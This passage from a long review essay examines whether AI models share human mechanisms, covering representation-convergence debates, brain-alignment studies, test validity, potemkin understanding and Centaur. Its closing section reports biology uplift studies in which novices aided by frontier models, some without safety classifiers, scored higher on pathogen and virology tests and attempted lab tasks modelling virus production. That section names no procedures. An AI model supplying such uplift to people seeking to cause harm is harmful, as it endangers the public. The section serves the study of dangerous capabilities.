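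The theorem requires the networks' final activity to match, up to an affine map, on every input. Equal evaluation scores are a much weaker condition, since two systems that each scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench could have no correct answer in common. Even identical answers would not be enough, since the Clock and Pizza networks gave the same answer to every sum but assigned different scores to the alternative answers.

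A test can also be hard for people without being hard in the sense of m(ε). Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but a simple electronic circuit can do the multiplication. TroubleshootingBench is hard for experts, yet a stored list of answers would get full marks. The general task of troubleshooting any laboratory procedure may well restrict the possible mechanisms much more. To base an argument on that task, an evaluator would have to show that the model can do it and that it requires most of the model's units.

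Yamins and Nayebi think that real networks may use a moderate or high share of their units. Larger language models keep getting better at predicting text, which suggests that the additional units help. This is reasonable, but it concerns text prediction in general, and one skill may need only a small part of the network. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing units or narrowing layers to find out how many units a task requires. They also speculate that brains have close to the minimum number of neurons they need, because redundant neurons would waste energy.

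In the approximate version of the zippering theorem, small mismatches can also grow, because each step back through the network can multiply the error by some factor. If the factor were 2, a mismatch at the output could correspond to one 1,024 times as large ten layers earlier. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the factors for real networks.

Finally, the theorems compare networks built from the same kinds of layers, although their number and width may differ. It is an open question whether a brain is similar enough to a transformer for the theorems to apply. A finite test passed by a large model and a person therefore doesn't meet the theorems' conditions. The principle could still be roughly true of real systems, and researchers have looked for signs of this by comparing models with each other and with brains.

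### Do capable models become more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Its reasoning resembles the contravariance principle, since every additional task rules out some ways of representing the world. But the hypothesis also covers models with different tasks, such as one trained on pictures and one trained on text, while contravariance concerns two solutions to the same task.

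In their main test, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they listed the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. They found that this overlap increased as language models became more capable.

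Vision models and language models clearly share some information about which pictures are alike, but most of their closest matches differ. On another set of pictures, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that a typical vision model and language model shared 9.1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 256 pictures, but only 0.85% among 16,384. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) had reported a similar drop. The overlap expected by chance falls even faster, from about 3.9% to 0.06%, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

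Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked whether the convergence was partly an artefact of model size. Besides neighbour overlap, researchers use global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among the examples. Even two unrelated representations get a higher CKA score when they have more dimensions relative to the number of examples. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 40-layer model and a 24-layer model have 960 pairs of layers between them, so the best pair will score fairly well by chance.

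Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with a random one, and repeating the whole comparison many times. This shows how high the best score gets when there is nothing to find. They set a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

with negative results set to zero. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the one for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which examples were close to each other, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, according to which only the local neighbourhoods converge.

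Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model has an observed score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.3, and a large model has an observed score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the large model looks less similar after calibration. This correction would be fair if the pair of layers with the best match also set the threshold, but the threshold comes from the pair with the highest chance score, which may be a different pair. A large model can therefore lose points because of a layer that contributed nothing to its observed score.

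They checked this on four families of language models. The scores measure how consistently CKA rises with model size, from 1 if it rises at every step to −1 if it falls at every step.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the observed scores grew faster than the thresholds. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend kept the same direction after calibration in all four model families.

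This is good evidence that Gröger and colleagues' result depends on their procedure, but it isn't good evidence that global convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Shi and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that LLaMA-1's trend reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best. Preparing the data differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer for both CKA and neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude only that global convergence remains an open question.

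*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, concluding that relationships between examples converge globally but distances do not. The researchers connected all the examples in each model with the shortest possible network of links, known as a minimum spanning tree. More capable models increasingly agreed on which examples were linked, even across the whole set, but agreed much less on the lengths of the links. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an example to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

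All sides accept that neighbourhoods become more alike, at least under the usual procedure. To explain this, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that models represent an object as a sum of its attributes, so a cat is close to a dog in every model that has learned that both are furry and have four legs. Models may weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances but leaves most of the neighbours in place. As predicted, models also agreed more about common words, which they had seen more often in training. If this explanation is right, the similarity comes from the objects and the data, and doesn't require the models to process them in the same way.

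### Do better models become more like brains?

The first comparisons with brains strongly supported the contravariance principle. About a year after AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current era of AI, Yamins and colleagues compared image-recognition networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system. Researchers in this field show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each neuron's response, and test its predictions on new pictures. This is similar to testing for weak alignment.

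Networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the neurons' responses. A network trained only to recognise objects even predicted those responses better than one trained directly to predict them. The order of the layers also roughly matched the order of the brain's visual areas. None of these similarities was built in, so it looked as though the task had forced networks and brains towards similar solutions.

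Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks became better at predicting the neurons' responses as their accuracy rose, but only until they correctly classified about 70% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection. At that point they explained about half of the variation in the responses. Among more accurate networks, their predictions became worse as accuracy rose.

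Linsley and colleagues found the same reversal with a second set of recordings and hundreds of networks. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, neither size, training data nor type explained which ones predicted the neurons best.

Research on language shows a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans and concluded that the studies support the Platonic hypothesis. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But one of the studies compared trained models with untrained models of the same size, because a larger model gives researchers more numbers to fit to the scans. With this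 control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. The evidence for a steady effect of capability is therefore weaker than the review's conclusion suggests.

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed eight Pythia models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' ability to predict activity in the brain's language network peaked after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. It rose together with their knowledge of grammar, which levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, while world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after that. The language network does little of the brain's general reasoning, so a model that learns to reason may be acquiring abilities that depend on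 other parts of the brain in people, rather than becoming less human overall.

Reading times can be used to compare language models with people. People slow down at unexpected words, and researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. In base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. If a model predicts words as people do, surprisal should be higher at the words where people slow down.

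At first, better language models also predicted human reading times better. But Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of current size predicted these times best after training on about two billion tokens, and less well after that. Two billion tokens is more text than a child would hear in a century. They attribute the poorer fit of large models mainly to the amount of training data. A model that has seen an obscure name thousands of times will assign it a high probability where most readers would slow down.

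In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), the models that best predicted reading times behaved like n-gram models, which guess a word from the few words before it and are far worse at language than modern systems. By contrast, *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) argues that researchers have been looking at the wrong layers, since predictions taken from the intermediate layers of large models can fit human reading at least as well as those of smaller models. However, a model's final predictions still determine what it writes, and so how it scores on a test.

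Defenders of the contravariance principle reply that it predicts similar solutions only for similar tasks under similar constraints. A network that labels internet photographs more accurately than any person, or predicts text from billions of pages, may no longer be doing a task that brains evolved or learned to do. This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful to evaluators. If a model scores far above the experts, the same reasoning suggests that it may have found a solution they don't use.

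Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and fairly small language models, so it can't establish how closely the leading models of late 2026 resemble people. It does show that models can stop becoming more humanlike, or become less so, while their accuracy continues to improve.

### Similar representations, different algorithms

Even if a model's representations closely matched a person's, the two could use them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, represents the months in a circle but finds a later month by ordinary addition. Someone who finds the same month by moving a finger around a circular calendar uses the same arrangement but a different method.

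A model doesn't need the skill to fit brain activity well. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained language models, with random weights, predicted brain activity about half as well as trained ones. Much of this seems to come from how their design combines each word with the words before it. The scores also depend on how researchers divide the data. They fell by about half when the team tested the trained models on new topics instead of other sentences from the same passages. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) concludes that researchers currently have no criterion for telling whether such predictions reflect a matching mechanism or only a superficial correlation.

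The opposite inference is also unsafe, because two networks can represent things differently and compute exactly the same outputs. If one represents a feature with the value 3 and multiplies it by 4, and another represents it with 6 and multiplies it by 2, both get 12. Scaling some features more than others changes the distances between examples, but a compensating change in the next layer's weights leaves every output the same.

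Shi and colleagues showed that ordinary training can produce such differences. They trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress data and reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs tested at each finite amount of data met the study's standard for agreement on distances. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. Whether the representations matched therefore depended on a detail of training, even though the best solutions with plain gradient descent all compute the same outputs.

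We learn more about mechanism from comparisons that measure what a system's decisions depend on. Linsley and colleagues made an online game, ClickMe, in which people highlight the parts of a picture that help identify the object. They compared the highlighted parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that best matched people captured about half of the variation in their choices. More accurate networks matched people much less closely and relied more on backgrounds and other cues that people ignore.

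Training networks to rely on the parts of images that people had highlighted reversed this. The networks then fitted the monkeys' neurons better too, and responded in a more human way to small changes designed to fool them. The networks could therefore learn human-like solutions, but training for accuracy alone had not led to them. Without the extra training, some networks relied partly on a photographer's watermark. A person and such a network may both label a photograph correctly, but if someone crops out the watermark, only the network is likely to start making mistakes.

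## What tests made for people measure in machines

Examiners write questions to catch the mistakes they know from experience that people make. Those who design picture tests for humans, for example, don't check whether anyone is relying on the photographer's watermark, because nobody would. This experience may not apply to a machine, so the same test can measure something different when a machine takes it.

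### Three accounts of a valid test

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the unobserved ability that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning. A test is valid if it measures its construct, but psychologists disagree about what this requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of validity and considers which one suits language models.

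In Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the construct it measures exists and differences in that construct cause differences in the scores. The scores must therefore have a real cause inside the test-taker, but whether it has to be the same cause as in humans depends on how we define the construct. If troubleshooting skill means the ability to find faults by any method, a human expert and a model could both have it. If it means a particular human way of working through a procedure, a model that finds faults differently doesn't have it, and no test could measure it in that model.

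Freiesleben considers this account too demanding for language models. Researchers have so far traced mainly narrow behaviours to mechanisms inside models, and he doubts that they can yet do the same for reasoning. But one of his narrow examples, addition, shows that the account can apply to a machine. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are a cause of its success at addition, though they don't add by carrying digits, as children learn to do at school.

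Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations. In one leading theory of human abilities, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, and reasoning consists of narrower tasks such as continuing a number series. A reasoning test is valid if its scores correlate with other scores as the network predicts, whatever internal cause produces them. But if researchers take the network from human psychology, the test is valid for models only if their scores correlate as people's do.

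Freiesleben prefers this account. He recommends starting from the human network because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person, though he accepts that researchers may have to revise the network for models. When the correlations don't fit, either the tests or the network may be wrong. He would usually suspect the tests first, since AI researchers validate theirs less carefully than psychologists do. But researchers who always blame the tests could keep adjusting them until the models look human.

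Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the inferences people draw from it. On their account, each inference needs its own evidence, including each claim readers base on a TroubleshootingBench score. The cause of the score inside the model matters only if someone makes a claim about it, and whether that cause is the same as in humans matters only if someone claims that the model works as people do. Freiesleben objects that this approach offers little help in working out what reasoning is. It is still the most useful of the three approaches for an evaluator mainly concerned with what readers will conclude from a score.

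On any of these accounts, a test can be valid for a machine that doesn't share the human mechanism. But psychologists validated their tests with evidence from people, so evaluators have to check whether that evidence holds for models.

### Does a question work in the same way for people and models?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests made for people and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead.

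Their main technical requirement is measurement invariance. Two pupils who are equally good at arithmetic should have the same chance of solving a word problem, whichever group they belong to. A problem about cricket scores might break this rule if one pupil grew up in England and the other in Finland. In symbols, a test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y),

where X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability, y for a particular level of it, g for the group, and F for the distribution of answers. Once we know someone's ability, knowing their group should not help us predict their answers.

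To check this, researchers often use a simple model of each question:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

Here α_i is a constant, ε_i is random noise, and λ_i, the loading, measures how strongly the answers to question i depend on the trait. If the loading differs between two groups, the question doesn't measure the trait equally well in both.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality questionnaire item that asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item is meant to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in their answers (0.60 squared). When GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

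This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the 470 people had different personalities, whereas the 100 sets of answers came from one model and differed only through partly random word choice. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small differences between attempts would also have little to do with personality. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 statements, so the researchers had to leave those out. They concede that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that the questionnaire also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to play different people.

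Average scores can hide such problems. Suppose a model picks "agree a little", worth 4 out of 5, for every statement. It gets a 4 for agreeing that it is talkative and a 2 for agreeing that it is quiet, because the second statement is scored in reverse. Its average for extraversion is 3, within the usual range of human averages, even though the two answers contradict each other.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that other researchers also found a poor fit between language models' answers and the human structure of personality. But it describes better results with methods designed for models. When researchers used one such method to analyse values in freely written text, the models' values largely followed the pattern psychologists have proposed for people. The multiple-choice format may therefore be part of the problem.

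Models can also treat particular questions differently from people. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model played many imaginary people and answered 14 questions that researchers had calibrated on real people. On 12 questions its answers were too predictable. A statistic that equals 1 when answers vary as much as expected was between 0.45 and 0.68 for the model and between 0.80 and 1.27 for people. The other two questions were about malware, and the model treated them as far harder, relative to the rest, than people had. The shift was 1.8 logits, which changes the odds of an answer by a factor of about six.

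Difficulty can also shift across a whole exam. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, in which ten models underestimated how hard the questions were for people. In both cases, researchers used models as stand-ins for human test-takers, so the results are stronger evidence of the limits of that imitation than of the models' own abilities.

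### Do the same abilities go together?

Colleagues who infer from a virologist's result on one test that she has other skills are relying on correlations between skills in people. The best known is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor called g.

Language models show the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that scores on eight benchmarks were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

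But Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in models mostly reflects their size, since larger models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, vocabulary, arithmetic skill and shoe size would be correlated in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because all three increase with age. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size separately from ability and applied it to results from a public leaderboard. It fitted the data better than the standard method, and the dominant factor disappeared. Human populations have no counterpart to a parameter count, so g in people needs another explanation.

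Correlations between specific tasks make for a better comparison. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models with downloadable weights on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. Three of the tasks test working memory, and for two of these, digit span and n-back, the researchers had scores from the same 345 people. In digit span, the test-taker repeats a list of digits. In n-back, the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two or three places earlier. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.317 among the people and 0.076 among the models. Measurement noise doesn't explain the difference, because the models' scores were very consistent.

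Beyond that one pair of tasks, Hou and colleagues compared all five tasks that the same 345 people had done. In people, tasks that psychologists put in the same category correlated more strongly with each other than with the rest, by 0.158, while in models the difference was −0.022. The gap between these two figures had a 95% interval from −0.102 to 0.371, so it could be due to chance. In a second group of people, the results depended on how the researchers scored one task.

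Hou and colleagues then tried to predict models' scores on one task from their scores on others. Using psychologists' groupings of the tasks didn't reliably improve the predictions, since about 15% of all possible random groupings worked at least as well. In simulations, the same method nearly always detected a grouping as strong as the one in people. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025), which covers 37 benchmarks and more than 80 models, also reports that abilities that correlate in people don't always correlate in models.

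The evidence so far suggests, but doesn't establish, that correlations between skills in humans are a poor guide to those in models. An evaluator who wants to predict one skill of a model from another should use correlations measured across models. Even if these matched the human correlations perfectly, they wouldn't show that the mechanisms are the same, because similar correlations can arise for different reasons, as with g.

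### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. A concept such as the haiku applies to an unlimited number of poems, yet we trust a student who can define it and identify a few examples. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to reveal the mistake.

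"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant statement as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, including f\*, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on every question in S must equal f\*. A person who misunderstands the concept therefore cannot answer every question in S correctly.

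Leap years are a small example. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. Suppose people misunderstand the rule in only two ways, and there are only four years to ask about.

| Interpretation | 1900 | 2000 | 2024 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (f\*) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Person who thinks every fourth year is a leap year | yes | yes | yes | yes |
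| Person who thinks years ending in 00 never are | no | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Excel | yes | yes | yes | no |

The years 2000 and 2100 form a keystone set, so an examiner can skip the other two questions. Anyone who gets 2100 right doesn't believe that every fourth year is a leap year, and anyone who gets 2000 right knows that some years ending in 00 are leap years.

The spreadsheet program Excel also gets 2000 and 2100 right, but it treats 1900 as a leap year. Its developers copied this error from an older program, Lotus 1-2-3, so that the two would be compatible. No one in the example makes only this mistake, so the examiner would wrongly conclude that Excel follows the rule. Four yes-or-no questions have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of answers. Correct answers to two of the questions leave four patterns, three of which contain an error. The exam works for people only because none of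 those three is in F_h.

Keystone questions are questions that people all answer correctly only if they understand a concept. When a language model answers them correctly but still makes an error with the concept elsewhere, Mancoridis and colleagues call the error a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages. They conclude that keystone questions are a valid test of a model if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

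This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A program might count only the years ending in 00 as leap years, which nobody in the example believes. It would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year and so fail the keystone questions. A human exam can therefore work for a machine with inhuman misunderstandings, as long as each one leads to a wrong answer on the exam.

### How often models fail after a correct definition

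Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by testing seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a concept understands it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

Models that had defined a concept correctly then had to use it by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

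The first figure is on a different scale. Guessing gives the right classification half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make chance performance equal 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified about 27% of the examples. That is fewer mistakes than in the other two tasks, where the rate of 0.40 means 40% of the answers were wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this doubling inflates the numbers. Correcting for guesses is reasonable, but putting the corrected figure next to two uncorrected ones is confusing. The post also makes the more serious objection that people, too, can often define a concept they cannot apply. Some of the test items were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still fail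 to spot it in a stranger's account of a family argument.

Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the tasks to people. GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. This example is convincing, but without human results we can't tell how many of the other errors people would also have made. The researchers also tried larger keystone sets, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions.

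In another, automated test, the models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. After the same doubling, the error rate was 0.62. In the published example, the model was asked how two people are related if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It first answered correctly that they are third cousins, then rejected that answer. But many people would also get this wrong or change their minds about it.

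The potemkin study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that its rates can't be taken as current. Hou and colleagues' more recent comparison includes human results, which the potemkin study lacks. In the n-back task, people are more likely to report a match by mistake if the letter appeared recently but in the wrong position in the sequence. The models showed this effect too, but they also reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters that didn't match, compared with 7% for people. The gap between models and people was no smaller for the nine largest models that answered without a separate reasoning stage.

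Other differences were smaller in larger models. In the Stroop task, the test-taker names a colour while ignoring a conflicting colour word. The conflict reduced people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%, but the nine larger models' results were much closer to people's. Hou and colleagues tested no proprietary models. They also didn't give people the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the format.

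The test format can mislead. The models' statements about their own confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than people's did, but the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers did so about as well as people's confidence ratings. The information was available inside the models, but they failed to report it, which is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call an auxiliary cause.

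Even if models made exactly the same mistakes as people, this would not establish a shared mechanism, because the condition F_l = F_h concerns patterns of answers, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. A person may think that every fourth year is a leap year because she learned the rule without the exception. A program could give the same wrong answers by looking them up in a stored list of years. The keystone questions would be equally valid for both. If the condition held, a pass would justify expecting the system to answer other questions about the concept correctly, which is all an evaluator needs for many purposes.

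### A model trained to choose as people do

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur to reproduce human choices, including bad ones. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments containing more than ten million decisions. Centaur predicts what a participant will do next.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise the conclusions Binz and colleagues drew. By their account, Binz and colleagues regard a model that can predict and simulate behaviour in every domain as a crucial step towards a unified theory of cognition, and Centaur as a candidate for such a theory. Binz and colleagues cite as support Centaur's success across many kinds of experiment and its ability to cope when an experiment's story is changed. They also report that the extra training made Centaur's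 internal activity better at predicting brain scans, but this kind of evidence can't by itself identify an algorithm.

Much of the dispute concerns the two-step task, a game about space travel. The player chooses one of two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On arrival, the player chooses between two aliens, who may have treasure. Suppose the first rocket makes an unusual trip to the second planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever led to treasure will take the first rocket again, while one who thinks about where the rockets usually go will switch to the second. People's choices show a mixture of the two strategies. When Binz and colleagues replaced the rockets with magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than several rival models.

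This shows that Centaur has learned more than the wording of one story. Its broad success also recalls Pylyshyn's argument that few algorithms will fit a whole pattern of human data. But Pylyshyn had in mind theories that fix the basic operations in advance, and Centaur's 70 billion parameters give it far more freedom to fit the data.

Da Pelo and colleagues accuse Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy", which is to assume that a machine that performs like a human also computes like one, and then to explain its output with theories of human thinking. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we should expect a good match whether or not its internal steps are human.

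To test whether Centaur's results are special, the researchers also gave five other language models information about the two-step task, including simulated rewards, but didn't train them on Psych-101. Some predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could read Centaur's probabilities directly but had to estimate the other models' by asking for each decision 150 times. They describe it as a methodological comparison, not a strict replication. Accurate prediction in this task doesn't show how a model works. If the comparison holds up, such accuracy also doesn't distinguish a supposed model of the mind from an ordinary language model with good instructions.

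Da Pelo and colleagues score Centaur against mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people in this task. They give it credit for keeping earlier events available, which counts for a sixth of the total, but none for having a limited working memory, learning from each reward, or combining the chance of reaching a planet with the value of what is there.

The zero for memory limits is fair, since Centaur can refer back to the whole session. The other two zeros are less well supported. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur can't learn during the game because its weights don't change. But it receives the full history before each choice, and it could keep a running estimate of each option's value in its internal activity. They also say that it has no explicit mechanism for planning, and they treat any planning-like behaviour as mere imitation of the function. Leela's chess network also had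 no search program when Jenner and colleagues tested it, yet they found that it represented future moves and used them. Experiments on Centaur's internal activity could test whether it does something similar. The charge of an ascription fallacy is right that good predictions don't prove that a model shares a human mechanism, but the model may still have learned one that wasn't built in.

### How people extrapolate from a model's answers

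Most users see how a model answers a few questions and then decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function. In their notation, b(x | x′, f) is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

A model that does at least as well as another on every test can still do worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If there are 100 questions of each type, a user who sees the first model fail at calculus uses it only for arithmetic, and all 100 answers are correct. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem trusts it with all 300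 questions, and 100 of the answers are wrong.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples based on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another one, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. Their revisions were fairly predictable, and a small language model trained on the survey could predict which pairs would lead to one. Participants were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a correct one.

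Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to compare eight models. They scored each belief b as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is high when people trust correct answers and doubt wrong ones. A larger α puts more weight on wrong answers. With α = 1, which suits someone who will use a model if it is more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 had the best average score, 0.569 after rescaling, and the much weaker Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, the order reversed. GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca first with 0.392.

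The gap behind this reversal is tiny, and it depends on predicted beliefs and a sample of 500 question pairs per model. The scores themselves are more informative. At α = 99 they depend almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, so for all eight models, a score of about 0.38 means that people would have been a little over 60% confident, on average, in wrong answers.

These models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's beliefs to change with experience. Their examples still show why the habits we learn from judging people can fail. In one puzzle, several members of a football team swap positions. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out Claire's position, but got Alice's wrong in an almost identical question. People who saw the correct answer about Claire became more confident that the model would get Alice's position right, as most of us would if a person had just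 solved the same kind of puzzle.

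## Dangerous capabilities in tests and in practice

Inferring real-world danger from a dangerous-capability evaluation is a bigger step than inferring performance on one football puzzle from performance on another. Evaluators test whether a model can answer questions about laboratory work, but governments and developers want to know whether it would help somebody cause harm. One way to find out is to measure uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have access to an AI system. Two groups of researchers measured uplift in biology and published their results in February 2026.

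### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task under one of these conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models could use several of the best from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

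Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%.

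Reflection AI compared its models with an expert score of 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On the same test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models didn't help with long-form virology, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper the task was based on, so those without models already had the most important source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. This result is therefore weak evidence that models can't help with long problems.

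*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices had to do physical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

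Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

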